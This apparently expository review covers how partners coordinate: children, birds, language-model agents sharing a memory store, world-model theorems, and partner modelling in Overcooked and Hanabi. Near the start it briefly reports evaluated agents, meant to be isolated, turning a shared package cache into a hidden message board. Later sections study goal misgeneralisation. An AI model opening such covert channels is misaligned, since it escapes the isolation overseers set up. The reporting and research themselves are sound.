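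To test this explanation, Maria Gräfenhain and colleagues, including Carpenter and Tomasello, used games that a child could play alone. The experimenter either invited the child to play and waited for the child to agree, or just started playing alongside. When she stopped, most three-year-olds who had accepted an invitation waited for her or tried to bring her back, while those who hadn't been invited mostly kept playing alone. The social-tool explanation doesn't fit the first group well, because those children didn't need her to play the game. But two-year-olds often waited or tried to bring her back in both conditions. They may have taken any side-by-side play as joint play, or just liked company. The case for a shared goal is therefore much stronger for three-year-olds than for children of the ages Warneken and his colleagues tested.

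Part of this dispute may not matter for an AI partner. Even a child who cares only about the toy has to notice that the adult isn't doing his part and might be persuaded to do it. That takes at least a simple model of the partner, whether or not the child thinks of the goal as shared. A rook that pulls whenever it sees a string has no such model, and it would be left with a loose string if its partner stopped halfway.

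### Two halves of a calculation

AI agents can also complete joint work without being told that they have partners. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating, supposedly in isolation from one another, noticed traces of each other in a shared software package cache and turned part of it into a message board. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) tested the more basic question of whether language-model agents would use each other's results if nothing disclosed that other agents existed.

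Each run had four agents, all copies of the same model. Two had small arithmetic problems they could solve alone, and the other two each had half of a calculation. In one run, for example, one agent had to add up the digits of 861298 and call the result C_B. Its instructions defined the final answer as C_A times C_B but didn't include a way to find C_A. The other agent had the number for C_A but lacked C_B. Neither could work out the answer, 1326, from its own instructions.

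All four agents could save named values in a store, list the names already there, and read the values. Their instructions described the store as a place to keep intermediate work, attached to the agent's own workspace, but all four agents shared it, and entries didn't show which agent had written them. The instructions also included the ordinary workflow advice to "check your workspace again before submitting".

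In the example, which used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, both agents looked in the store and found it empty. Each computed its half and saved it under the name in its instructions. They looked again, found a second name, read the missing value and submitted 1326. In the main experiment, both linked GPT-6 Astra agents gave the right answer in 48 of 50 runs. A second researcher, who rebuilt the experiment from a written protocol and the original prompts, got 50 of 50.

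Other models did much worse, mostly because they saved nothing. The linked agents running Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash never wrote to the store in 100 runs of the original experiment, so their partners had nothing to find. But when the researchers put the missing values in the store beforehand, the same model's agents found and used them in every run.

In runs where a listing displayed one agent's entry to another, at least one agent almost always went on to read another agent's entry. This happened in 213 of 215 runs in the original version and 280 of 286 in the rebuilt one. Reading an entry did not ensure that agents used it correctly. With the small model GPT-5 nano, agents read each other's entries in 45 of 49 runs, but both linked agents gave the right answer in only 15.

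To check that the shared store was responsible, Abrahamsson and colleagues gave each agent a private store and left the instructions unchanged. GPT-6 Astra's joint success fell from 49 of 50 runs to none, and from 47 of 50 to none in the rebuilt version.

Removing the advice to check the workspace again did almost as much damage. With it, GPT-6 Astra agents read each other's entries in all 50 runs. Without it, they did so in 1 of 50, in both versions of the experiment. Every linked agent still checked the workspace at the start, when it was empty, but the partner's first entry typically came one step later, and none looked again. Many also stopped saving their own half. Like the rooks, the agents did nothing on their own to secure the timing their success depended on; they needed a routine instruction to check again.

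The study gives little reason to think that the agents meant to help anyone, though their behaviour looks cooperative. GPT-6 Astra's linked agents saved a result in all 50 runs with a shared store and all 50 with a private one, as if they were keeping notes for themselves. The researchers also searched the reasoning recorded in the original version for any mention of another worker or process. They found such mentions for 21 of the 381 linked agents that had read another agent's entry, and for none of GPT-6 Astra's 100. Recorded reasoning may omit things that influence a model, so this search is weaker evidence than the private-store result. Abrahamsson and colleagues write that "nothing in the measure requires, or establishes, that they intended to coordinate".

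The agents in the experiment may well have had an internal goal model, though, since each one's instructions stated exactly what the final answer was. The instructions didn't mention that another agent needed the same answer and held the other half. So the study is evidence that joint work can succeed without a partner model or a shared intention, at least in a task like this one, but not that it can succeed when no partner has any grasp of the outcome. The same limit applies to the evidence from the rooks, which presumably wanted the food.

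### Coordination carried by the environment

Stigmergy is coordination through traces that actions leave in a shared medium. Biologists first used the term to describe how termites build nests. A termite doesn't need to know its neighbour's plans if the state of the mound is enough to prompt its next action. The store worked the same way, because one agent's saved number cued the other's next step. The string is similar. It combines two pulls into one movement of the tray, and an animal holding one end can feel the other end being pulled.

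These arrangements leave the partners with little to work out, but they depend on someone getting the details right. *Paying attention pays off* reports that keas succeeded less often when the string was shorter or the delay was longer. A short string presumably leaves less slack, so a bird that starts too early loses its chance sooner. Both linked agents had seen "C_A" and "C_B" in their instructions, so each saved its half in the store under a name the other would recognise. If they had invented their own labels, an agent reading the store might not have known which entry it needed. All the agents in a run were copies of one model, and nobody has tested this set-up with a mixture of models.

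The tasks also stayed the same throughout. The rope worked the same way in every trial, and the formula didn't change while the agents were calculating. If the formula had changed from a product to a sum and only one agent had received the new version, the store would still have supplied the correct halves, but the agents would have submitted different answers. The store would not have revealed the disagreement, because it held only the two halves and not their purpose.

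Wrong entries would also cause trouble. In the example run, the two agents with problems of their own happened to save their answers under the same name. One of them saved 52, read back 77, noticed the error, and submitted 52. It could do that because it had all the information it needed to work out its own answer. A linked agent that read a wrong value for C_A couldn't have caught the mistake this way, because it didn't have the number that C_A came from. It would have needed to ask the other agent to check.

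None of the successful runs needed that kind of repair. With the private store, the missing half never came, and GPT-6 Astra's agents used the store more than before, listing its contents and rereading their own entries. They had no way to send a message and no reason to think there was anyone to ask, so the experiment can't show whether they would have asked for help.

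## When does good teamwork require an internal model of the goal and the partner?

The rooks and the agents with a shared store had very little to work out, because much of their coordination came through the string and the store. The roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed more generally in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so a machine that keeps sensing and reacting can behave intelligently without building an internal copy of the world. By contrast, Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby claimed in 1970 that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, point out that their theorem proves much less. It establishes that some optimal regulator responds to each state of the system in a fixed way, which could mean doing the same thing in every state.

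Since 2024, researchers have proved stronger results. They show that if an agent performs well over a range of situations, it must contain a world model, which in these papers means an estimate of how likely each outcome is, given the current situation and the action taken.

### Coping with changes to the environment

Richens and Everitt study an agent that makes a single decision. Its score, or utility, depends on the decision and on variables in the environment, some of which the agent may not observe. Somebody then changes the environment and tells the agent how, and the agent has to decide without practice under the new conditions. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already had a certain treatment. She can't experiment on them, so she has to know how the treatment affects their diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms.

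The theorem makes two assumptions about the task. The decision mustn't influence the variables that the score depends on, and no single policy (a rule for turning observations into decisions) may be best under all conditions. There is also a demanding assumption about performance. If $\sigma$ is a change, $U$ the utility, $\pi_\sigma$ the agent's policy after the change and $\pi^*_\sigma$ the best possible policy, then

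$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi_\sigma}[U] \ge \mathbb{E}^{\pi^*_\sigma}[U] - \delta \quad \text{for every } \sigma.$$

The agent's regret, the gap between its expected score and the best possible one, is never more than $\delta$. The changes include fixing or shifting the value of any variable, and every random mixture of such changes.

For almost all tasks of this kind, the agent's policies then determine an approximate causal model of everything that affects the score. The model specifies which variables directly cause which others, and how likely each value $v_i$ of a variable is, given the values $pa_i$ of its direct causes. If $P$ is the true probability and $P'$ the recovered one,

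$$|P'(v_i \mid pa_i) - P(v_i \mid pa_i)| \le \gamma(\delta),$$

where $\gamma(0)=0$ and $\gamma$ grows in proportion to $\delta$ while $\delta$ is small. So a perfect agent's choices reveal the exact causal model, and a good agent's choices reveal an approximation that may leave out weak causal links. The exceptions are finely tuned environments, such as one in which a variable changes how widely the scores vary but never their average.

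The proof works by finding the point at which the agent switches from one choice to another. Suppose an agent plans a canteen's menu and scores 1 if it serves what the guest wants, soup or salad, and 0 otherwise. To find $p$, the chance that a guest wants soup when the weather is cold, we tell the agent that we will make the weather cold with probability $q$ and otherwise make sure the guest wants salad. The guest then wants soup with probability $qp$, so a perfect agent plans soup only when $qp$ is above one half. If we raise $q$ from zero and the agent switches from salad to soup at 0.625, then $p$ must be 0.5 divided by 0.625, which is 0.8. We can repeat this for warm weather, and if the answer is different, the weather influences what guests want.

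Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find low-regret policies. They sum up their view under the heading "No competence without understanding", where understanding means having learned a causal model. But the competence they mean is unusually broad, covering changes to every variable in the environment. They expect an agent that copes with fewer changes to have learned a less complete model.

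### Pursuing many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, keep the environment fixed and vary the goals instead. Their agent acts repeatedly, and its actions change the state of the environment. They assume that:

- there are finitely many states, and the agent can get from any state to any other;
- the agent has at least two actions, and the probabilities of their results never change;
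- the agent sees the whole state and doesn't act at random.

A goal is a list of sub-goals to achieve in order, or a choice between several such lists, and its depth is the length of the longest list. The agent has to do reasonably well at every goal $\psi$ of depth up to $n$:

$$P(\tau \models \psi \mid \pi, s_0) \ge (1-\delta)\,\max_{\pi'} P(\tau \models \psi \mid \pi', s_0).$$

The left side is the chance that the course of events $\tau$ achieves the goal if the agent starts in state $s_0$ and follows its policy $\pi$. This chance must be at least $1-\delta$ times what the best policy could manage. Now let $p$ be the true chance that a particular action leads from one particular state to another. For $n$ greater than 1, anyone who can query the policy can calculate an estimate $\hat{p}$ that satisfies

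$$|\hat{p} - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The estimate gets better as the agent fails less often or masters longer goals. Suppose pressing a stove's igniter lights the ring 80% of the time, and $\delta$ is 0.1. If the agent can handle goals of depth 11, the estimate is within 0.19 of the truth, and at depth 101 it is within 0.06. For an event with a 1% chance, the possible error at depth 101 is about 0.015, so the agent could treat the event as impossible and still meet the requirement.

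We can recover the figure for the igniter by offering the agent a choice between two goals. Both involve pressing the igniter ten times from the same starting state. The first goal is for the ring to light at most $r$ times, and the second is for it to light more than $r$ times. The better choice is "more than seven" when $r$ is 7, with a 68% chance of success, and "at most eight" when $r$ is 8, with a 62% chance. A perfect agent therefore switches goals between $r = 7$ and $r = 8$, from which we can infer that the igniter works about eight times in ten. An imperfect agent may switch slightly early or late, and more presses give a finer estimate.

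However, Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent looks only one step ahead, its choices put no useful limits on the probabilities, even if it is perfect at every goal it can achieve with its next action. To light the ring now, it only needs to know which action is most likely to work. It will press the better of two igniters whether their chances of working are 80% and 30% or 60% and 59%.

Richens and colleagues also tried their method on agents that broke the assumptions. In a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, every agent they trained failed completely at some goals. The average error in the recovered model was still low, and it fell as the agents mastered longer goals.

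The theorem proves that the agent's policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses the model, for instance to plan. The theorem alone therefore doesn't show that the model helps cause the agent's behaviour.

### Hidden states and imperfect agents

Two papers from 2026 extend these results to agents that act partly at random and can't see the whole state. One of them, Cifuentes's *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, also finds that the agent needn't be as general as the original theorem assumed. But Cifuentes notes that the goals central to the 2025 proof require an agent to tell which of two events is more likely, not to move intelligently around the world. This makes the theorem less surprising, because an agent that reliably picks the more likely event must have information about likelihoods. A partner could be good at chopping,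 carrying and keeping out of the way without being good at judging which of two events is more likely.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, requires the agent to do well only on average over a set of test tasks. Nayebi calls the results selection theorems because good performance on the tests selects for certain internal structures, including memory. Suppose two histories end with the same observation, but the right bet about what comes next is "yes" after one and "no" after the other. An agent whose memory is the same in both cases can't tell them apart. If the right answer has a 90% chance each time and the agent always bets "yes", it wins 90% of the time after one history and 10% after the other. Its average is 50%, which is 44% less than the 90% it could have achieved. An agent with a much smaller shortfall must remember something that distinguishes the two histories.

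Nayebi also proves that simple bets don't identify an event's probability. If an event is more likely than not, a perfect agent will bet on it whether its chance is 60% or 90%. Recovering the probability requires further bets, in which the agent chooses between the event and lotteries with known odds. No theorem of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish between situations if its tasks never require it to.

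*World Models in Pieces* (2026) raises an objection to recovering models from behaviour. If an agent doesn't meet the performance requirement in the real environment, one can construct a false model of the environment in which the same behaviour would meet it. Someone who sees only the agent's choices therefore can't tell which model is right, and no method that only finds a model that explains those choices can guarantee high accuracy for every probability. This is compatible with the experiment by Richens and colleagues, who measured the average error, which can be low even if the estimate for one rare but important event is badly wrong.

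### Is a partner part of the environment?

To the agent, a partner's actions are part of how the environment changes. If the partner has fixed habits and the agent can see everything relevant, the 2025 theorem applies to a shared kitchen just as it applies to an igniter. An agent that performs well on enough long goals in that kitchen must have information about things like how likely the partner is to fill the pot.

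But partners often break the assumptions, because they may learn, which changes the probabilities, and because the agent can't directly see their skills or wishes. Nayebi's memory result helps with hidden skills. If a fast partner and a slow one have left the kitchen looking the same, but the agent should now act differently with each, it can't do well with both unless its memory distinguishes them.

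An agent needn't store this information as a separate description of the partner. *Position* (2024), a paper on theory-of-mind benchmarks for language models, distinguishes predicting a partner's behaviour from responding well to it. The best action depends on what the partner will do, so designers often have agents learn a model of the partner. But the paper notes that an agent's policy may not need one. The policy might map the observation "the pot is still empty after two minutes" directly to the action "fill the pot".

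The theorems also don't require the agent to understand why a goal matters. To use Richens and Everitt's method, we have to know the scoring rule in advance, and in the 2025 theorem the agent receives each goal as an input. An agent told to light the ring and then boil the pot needs information about igniters and water, but it doesn't need to know that a guest is coming.

An agent that succeeds at many different goals from the same starting point must act differently depending on which goal it receives, so something inside it must carry information about the goal and affect what it does. This is enough for an internal goal model as defined here, but it is far from full comprehension. An agent that only ever has one goal doesn't need even this, because training can build the goal into its behavior.

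### When knowing the partner pays

A small calculation illustrates when information about a partner is useful. Suppose an agent and its partner make soup, with one serving the last soup while the other prepares the next. The agent takes 2 minutes for either job. Partner A prepares in 1 minute and serves in 3, while partner B prepares in 3 minutes and serves in 1. The slower job sets the pace, so the pair finishes a soup every 2 minutes if the partner does its faster job and every 3 minutes if it does its slower one.

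| Soups per hour | Partner prepares | Partner serves |
|---|---|---|
| With partner A | 30 | 20 |
| With partner B | 20 | 30 |

An agent that always has its partner prepare makes 30 soups an hour with partner A and 20 with partner B. If the two partners are equally common, it averages 25, while an agent that can tell them apart gets close to 30. If 90% of partners are like A, the agent with the fixed rule averages 29. If only A ever appears, it scores the same as an agent with a detailed model of A.

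Even with both partners around, the agent may not need much of a model. It could follow the rule "swap jobs if a soup takes 3 minutes". With B, it would lose one minute on the first soup and then make a soup every 2 minutes. If each cook keeps the same job until told to swap, the agent doesn't have to remember anything about B, because the current division of labour records what it needs to know. But if the agent has to assign the jobs afresh for every soup, it must remember which arrangement worked, and that memory would be a very small partner model.

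Information about the partner is also useless if the agent can't act on it. If a head chef has ordered the partner to prepare, knowing that B is slow at preparing doesn't speed up the soup. A very fast agent has little use for the information either. If it took only 20 seconds for each job, it could make 90 soups an hour by itself. Dividing the jobs would limit the pair to 60 soups an hour, because neither partner can do either job in less than a minute.

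### Partner models in Overcooked

Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, ran an experiment with the same basic structure. Their agent played Overcooked-AI with partners who could either put ingredients in the pot or serve the soup. The agent was a recurrent neural network, so it carried an internal state from each time step to the next and could use it as memory. The researchers trained it by rewarding deliveries and, early on, intermediate steps such as putting onions in the pot. They didn't reward it for predicting its partner or give it a special component for doing so.

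The partners differed in how long they had to wait between actions. For training, the researchers picked a separate wait for each job from 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 and 9 time steps. For testing, they used 0, 2, 3, 8 and 10, so many test partners had speeds or combinations of speeds that the agent had never encountered. The agent's own wait was always 2 time steps. The agent had an extra action that set its partner's job, so it could assign fast preparers to preparing and fast servers to serving.

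The researchers compared this agent with three baselines:

- a network without memory;
- a recurrent network that had trained with only one partner;
- a recurrent network that had trained with the full range of partners but couldn't choose their jobs.

Across five small kitchens, the main agent made more soup than either the network without memory or the one trained with a single partner, and it was better at assigning its partners to the job they were faster at. So memory and varied training partners both helped. We can't tell from this comparison how reliably training produces such an agent, because the researchers trained each type five times per kitchen and kept only the highest-scoring run.

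They then recorded each recurrent network's internal states while it worked with 46 different partners, and trained probes to predict the partner's speed at each job from those states. At the start of an episode, when the network hadn't yet seen its partner do anything, the probes did no better than ones trained on random numbers. Accuracy then rose for all three recurrent networks. It was highest for the main agent and lowest for the network that couldn't choose its partner's job, although that network had met just as many kinds of partner. Being able to act on the information made a difference, as it did in the soup calculation.

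The result for the network trained with a single partner is harder to explain. That network never had to tell partners apart, yet the probes read partners' speeds from it more accurately than from the network that had trained with all of them but couldn't direct them. One possible reason is that a recurrent network's state reflects much of what has happened so far, and more happens in a kitchen with a fast partner. The probes may therefore have found information that the network had not learned to use, and the same could be true of the main agent. The probes' test was also easy, because the researchers trained them on 16 episodes with each partner and tested them on the other 4, never on a new partner.

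Another experiment gives some evidence that the agent does use the information. The researchers trained an agent on episodes of 600 time steps, in half of which the partner changed partway through. In the tests, they always switched at step 300 from a partner who was faster at preparing to one who was faster at serving. Soup production rose again after the change in all three kitchens. The agent mostly told the first partner to prepare and the second to serve. Its internal states also shifted towards those from episodes with the second kind of partner throughout.

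The agent's instructions changed, so something in the agent must have responded to the new partner. But the instructions and the states that the probes read could both have changed because the kitchen looked different. To test whether a particular state controls the instructions, the researchers would have to alter that state directly, as others did with the Golden Gate Bridge feature.

The last experiment used "blind" agents, which could sense only their own position, the direction they were facing and what they were holding. Their partners, which ranged from reliable to completely random, only prepared ingredients. The blind agents had to judge a partner by the effects of its work. With new partners, blind recurrent agents made an average of 9.43 soups per episode if they had trained with varied partners and 5.8 if they had trained with only one. Blind agents without memory made 1.08.

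Mon-Williams and colleagues take these scores as evidence that even the blind agents modelled their partners. The gap between 9.43 and 5.8 supports this, because both kinds of agent had memory and differed only in their training partners. The score of 1.08 is weaker evidence. An agent that can neither see the pot nor remember what it has added would struggle with any partner, so its low score may have little to do with modelling partners.

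The researchers also had to choose the main agent's speed carefully. When they made it faster, it settled on a policy that ignored its partner's abilities, like the cook who can make 90 soups an hour alone. When they made it slower, it struggled to learn any effective policy. This is why the paper's title includes "But Only When It Matters". A designer who wants an agent to model its partners can't assume that training it on a cooperative game will be enough.

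These agents modelled only how fast or reliable their partners were. The reward fixed the goal of delivering soup before the first episode, and no partner ever wanted a different dish. The agents therefore had no more reason to represent the goal than a cook who only ever meets partner A has to represent partners. To give them a reason, the researchers would have to vary what the partners wanted and let the agents find out by watching them. For example, if one partner was cooking for a guest who couldn't eat onions, an agent that kept filling the pot with onions would no longer score well.

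## What happens when the partner or the task changes?

The recurrent cooks that Mon-Williams and colleagues trained coped well with unfamiliar partners, but they had practised with partners of many speeds. Many earlier agents had practised only with copies of themselves, and they often did badly with anyone else. An agent that fails in a novel situation may not understand the shared goal, or it may never have practised anything similar. Either could cause trouble when the partner or the goal changes, or when something disturbs the work.

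### Private conventions

In one of the Overcooked kitchens, two cooks share a ring-shaped corridor. They can go clockwise or anticlockwise, as long as both go the same way. Suppose an agent in self-play happens to go clockwise slightly more often at first. Its partner is a copy with the same habit, so going clockwise gets more soup delivered, and training strengthens the habit. The agent learns a convention that works perfectly with its copies, but it has no experience with a partner who goes the other way.

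Conventions matter even more in the card game Hanabi. In the two-player version, the partners build five piles of cards, one for each colour, in order from 1 to 5, for a perfect score of 25. Each player sees only the other's hand, and they can communicate only by giving hints from a limited supply. A hint points out all the cards of one colour or one number in the partner's hand, so good players read more into it than its literal content. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) mentions agents that learned to use the hints "red" and "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was playable. No person would guess that, nor would an agent that had learned a different code. In *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), learning agents from separate training runs scored barely above zero when paired.

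In 2021, Siu, Peña and colleagues, in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, collected the published average scores of many agents, including these four:

| Agent | With a copy of itself | With other AI agents | With people |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 24.0 | 3.0 | not reported |
| SAD+AUX | 24.0 | 21.1 | 9.2 |
| Other-Play | 24.1 | 22.5 | 15.8 |
| Intentional AI | 12.6 | 13.8 | 15.0 |

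SAD and SAD+AUX both learned by self-play, and SAD+AUX was also trained to predict whether cards were playable. Other-Play's training method discourages arbitrary choices, such as giving one of two interchangeable colours a special meaning. Intentional AI follows hand-written rules and, according to *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021), uses an explicit mental model of the human player. The same paper reports that pairs of people on a popular Hanabi website score 17 on average.

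These scores come from studies with different partners and procedures, so small differences mean little. But SAD+AUX lost more than half its score when its partner was a person, while Intentional AI did better with people than with itself. An agent's self-play score is a poor predictor of how it will do with a human.

### New partners in the kitchen

Carroll and colleagues introduced Overcooked-AI to study this problem. They recorded pairs of people playing in five kitchens, split the recordings into two sets, and trained a program on each set to imitate the players' moves. They used one imitator as a training partner for some of the agents and the other as a stand-in for a human in the tests.

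Self-play agents scored high with copies of themselves and far lower with the stand-in. An agent that had trained with that same stand-in did much better with it, so the stand-in's clumsiness doesn't fully explain the drop. Agents that had trained with the first imitator also did better than the self-play agents. Training agents in a population of three, which might have made them more flexible, didn't solve the problem.

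The researchers then recruited 60 people, each of whom played all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agent trained with an imitator did better than the other two types in three kitchens and about as well as the better of them in the remaining two. The gap was smaller than in the simulations, perhaps because people adapted to their partners. In one cramped kitchen, for instance, the self-play agent always carried soup along the same route, and people learned to keep out of its way.

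The statistical result also depends on which games one counts. Carroll and colleagues removed 41 games in which people seemed to be testing the agent's limits instead of cooperating. With those games included, the advantage over self-play was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06), but the advantage over population training remained.

In one kitchen with two pots, the self-play agent had learned to use only the top one. When a person began filling the bottom pot, the agent waited for them to deliver the soup from the top one. The agent apparently hadn't learned that the goal was to deliver soup from either pot.

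However, a partner can represent the goal and still fail. Carroll and colleagues also built a planner that computed a near-optimal joint plan for delivering soups and recalculated it after each move. The planner had the task written into it and wasn't trained, so narrow training can't explain its failure. Its score still dropped sharply with the stand-in, seemingly mostly because it planned for a partner that moved as efficiently as it did. Giving the planner an exact model of the stand-in improved its score. When it used the other imitator as its partner model, it often got stuck in a loop and delivered little or nothing. The researchers could test planners in only two kitchens, but the result suggests that representing the goal doesn't make up for having the wrong model of the partner.

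The agents from 2019 are now mainly of historical interest. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) had 73 people play with six kinds of agent in one of two kitchens from the original set. The researchers' own agent had trained with a range of partners in many computer-generated kitchens, but never in those two. It still scored higher than the other five, four of which had trained in the test kitchen. People also rated it as more adaptable, less frustrating and less likely to get in their way. The study didn't include pairs of people, so we can't tell how close the agent came to a good human partner.

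### A good score with an unpopular partner

Other-Play's designers built it to work with strangers, so Siu and colleagues expected people to like it. They asked 29 adults to play three games with Other-Play and three with SmartBot, which follows hand-written rules based on common human conventions. The players didn't know which partner was which.

Scores with SmartBot and the learned agent didn't differ significantly (p = 0.709), though a study this small could miss a modest difference. The players clearly preferred SmartBot on nearly every measure, including trust and teamwork. According to MIT's *Artificial intelligence is smart, but does it play well with others?*, the players found the learned agent unpredictable and unreliable, and felt negatively about it even when the team scored well.

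SmartBot's programmer gave it conventions that people already knew, so they could read its hints. Its popularity therefore doesn't show that it understood the game or its partner any better. Other-Play avoided arbitrary codes, but a code that isn't arbitrary can still be unfamiliar to people.

In a larger study, *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025) tested eight Hanabi agents with 241 people. The final score only weakly predicted how much people liked an agent, which supports the distinction between score and preference. Better predictors included how varied the agent's actions were, how well it worked with other AI agents, and how often it made plainly good or bad moves. A person who sees a plainly bad move, such as an agent discarding a card it knows to be playable, may reasonably doubt that the agent knows what the team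 is trying to do, even if the team recovers and scores well.

### When something disturbs the work

A familiar partner can also do something unexpected, or the work can reach an unusual state. Because such cases are rare, average scores may hide failures in them. Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, therefore borrowed the unit test from software engineering, where programmers write awkward inputs and check that the program gives the right output for each.

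In their Overcooked tests, the researchers put an agent in a situation where a person could easily see what it should do, and gave it limited time to do it. For example:

- a finished soup is on the counter, and the agent should deliver it;
- the agent is standing in the way of a partner who insists on delivering a soup, and should move;
- the partner has stopped moving, as a person who leaves to answer the phone might, and the agent should take over their tasks.

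None of the trained agents passed more than 65% of the tests. These agents could fail just because someone had left irrelevant dishes on a counter. A hand-built planner did much better. It listed the tasks that needed doing, such as putting an onion in the pot, chose one and worked out the moves. It passed 86% of the tests with unusual kitchen states and 95% of those with awkward partners. It also passed 75% of the tests that were supposed to require memory, although it had almost none, so an agent can evidently pass many of those tests by reacting to what it sees.

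The planner had never practised any of these situations, so its results are some evidence that representing the tasks explicitly helps with disturbances. But the same people designed the planner and wrote the tests, and both reflect their idea of sensible behaviour.

When Knott and colleagues started the agents' training games from positions that had come up in games between people, the agents passed more tests, but their average scores stayed the same or fell. A designer who looked only at average scores would have had no reason to keep the change.

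Unit tests check whether an agent does the right thing with what it can see. When teammates have different information, a partner may also need to share some of it. Nathan McNeese, Mustafa Demir, Nancy Cooke and colleagues studied such teams in experiments by Arizona State University and the US Air Force. Two people flew a simulated drone with a software pilot, which didn't offer them information before they asked for it.

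This is a bigger problem during a disturbance than in routine work. In routine flight, the camera operator can learn which questions to ask the pilot and when. But if the pilot unexpectedly has to take a slower route, a camera operator who is counting on the original arrival time may not know there is anything to ask about.

The pilot's silence doesn't show that it had no model of the goal. Stefik's customer wanted his stove to work and still didn't mention the fishing weight. To volunteer the right information, a partner has to register that someone else needs it and doesn't have it. A partner model can supply this, but so can a rule to announce every change of route. The rule would work only for the kinds of change its programmer had thought of.

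### When the goal comes apart from its stand-in

Sometimes an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character jumps over obstacles and dodges enemies to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, and reaching it was the only way to earn a reward. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

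Goal misgeneralisation means that the agent competently pursues something that only coincided with the intended goal during training. It differs from an ordinary loss of skill, in which the agent gets stuck or wanders about. To make the distinction precise, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a course of events $\tau$. On one, the system was pursuing some reward $R$. On the other, it was a "device" $d$, a program that wasn't aiming at anything. They calculate how likely $\tau$ is on each:

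$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d).$$

Here $\eta$ is the plausibility of each reward or device before anyone has seen the behaviour. An agent's goal has misgeneralised if the agent earns little reward but $p_{\text{agt}}$ exceeds $p_{\text{dev}}$ on average. In a small grid world, the formula gave a probability of 0.9999 that a system heading for the goal's old location was pursuing a goal. For a system that had memorised one route and got lost when it started elsewhere, the probability was 0.07. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

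This definition concerns behaviour, much like Dennett's intentional stance, but the researchers also looked inside the CoinRun agent. One part of its network chose the moves, and another estimated how much reward was still to come. The estimate was highest at the end of the level, and a visible coin made no noticeable difference to it. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, although the estimate had been highest just before the wall. So the part that estimated reward favoured reaching the wall, the part that chose the moves favoured moving right, and neither tracked the coin.

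Other games produced similar mistakes. One agent learned to open chests with keys in mazes that had twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the proportions, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Another agent, trained to find a yellow line, chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. This was a mistake only if the designer cared about lines, and nothing in the agent's training had indicated whether shape or colour mattered.

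None of these agents had a partner, but the same thing can happen in joint work. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a version of Overcooked with both onions and tomatoes. Tomato soup took many extra moves, so the agent's training partners all made onion soup. They varied in other ways, so the agent could adapt to different styles of making onion soup, but it never had to distinguish what its partner wanted from making onion soup. With a person who disliked onions and collected only tomatoes, the agent spoiled the tomato soup.

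These networks had to learn their goals from rewards alone. A language-model agent can also receive its goal in words, so the person could tell it to make tomato soup. We therefore can't infer from the experiments with small networks how often a language model would make the same mistake. It could still make that mistake if its training and instructions fit two goals and the person hasn't noticed the ambiguity.

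### Too little understanding or too little variety?

A simpler explanation for each of these failures is that the agent's training was too narrow. Carroll and colleagues raised this possibility about their own results. The imitators moved more randomly than self-play agents did, so an agent that trained with one may have done better because it encountered more situations, not because the imitator resembled people. They thought this unlikely because population training hadn't helped and the planner, which could handle any situation, had failed too. But they proposed testing it by training one agent through self-play on arbitrary kitchens to see whether it developed habits general enough to work with people.

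Kunal Jha and colleagues carried out a version of this test in 2025. Zhang and colleagues report that self-play across many generated kitchens was enough for an agent to coordinate effectively with people it had never played with. This strongly supports the variety explanation, because the agent had not trained with people or imitations of them.

Changing the kitchen doesn't prevent every private convention, though. Zhang and colleagues used a simple task in which two agents earn a reward only if they go to the same one of two locations. An agent that had trained by self-play with many pairs of locations coped well with new locations but less well with a new partner. When both were new, it earned about half as much as an agent that had also trained with varied partners. Because the two locations are equally good places to meet, training on more pairs doesn't help an agent predict which one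 a new partner will choose.

"More variety" therefore explains little unless it specifies what has to vary. The CoinRun levels already differed in their obstacles and layout, but those differences didn't help the agent learn about the coin. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels, the agent became much better at pursuing it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading coins across the last fifth of the level was enough to prepare an agent for coins anywhere.

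The choice of training partners also matters. In *Behavioral Evaluation of Hanabi Rainbow DQN Agents and Rule-Based Agents* (2020), Canaan, Gao and colleagues trained agents with rule-based partners and found that most learned to play well only with partners they had trained with, but that training with one particular partner produced a much more general strategy. Knott and colleagues found that training with a population of imitators helped their agents, while training with a population of more varied planners had no effect or made them worse. They suspected that so much variety had made the task too hard to learn.

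The two explanations are also compatible. Narrow training explains how the agent came to pursue the wrong thing, and a missing or mistaken goal model describes the resulting fault. Moving the coin during training presumably works because the network then has to respond to the coin to earn its reward. If varied training works by producing better internal models, its success is not evidence that such models are unnecessary.

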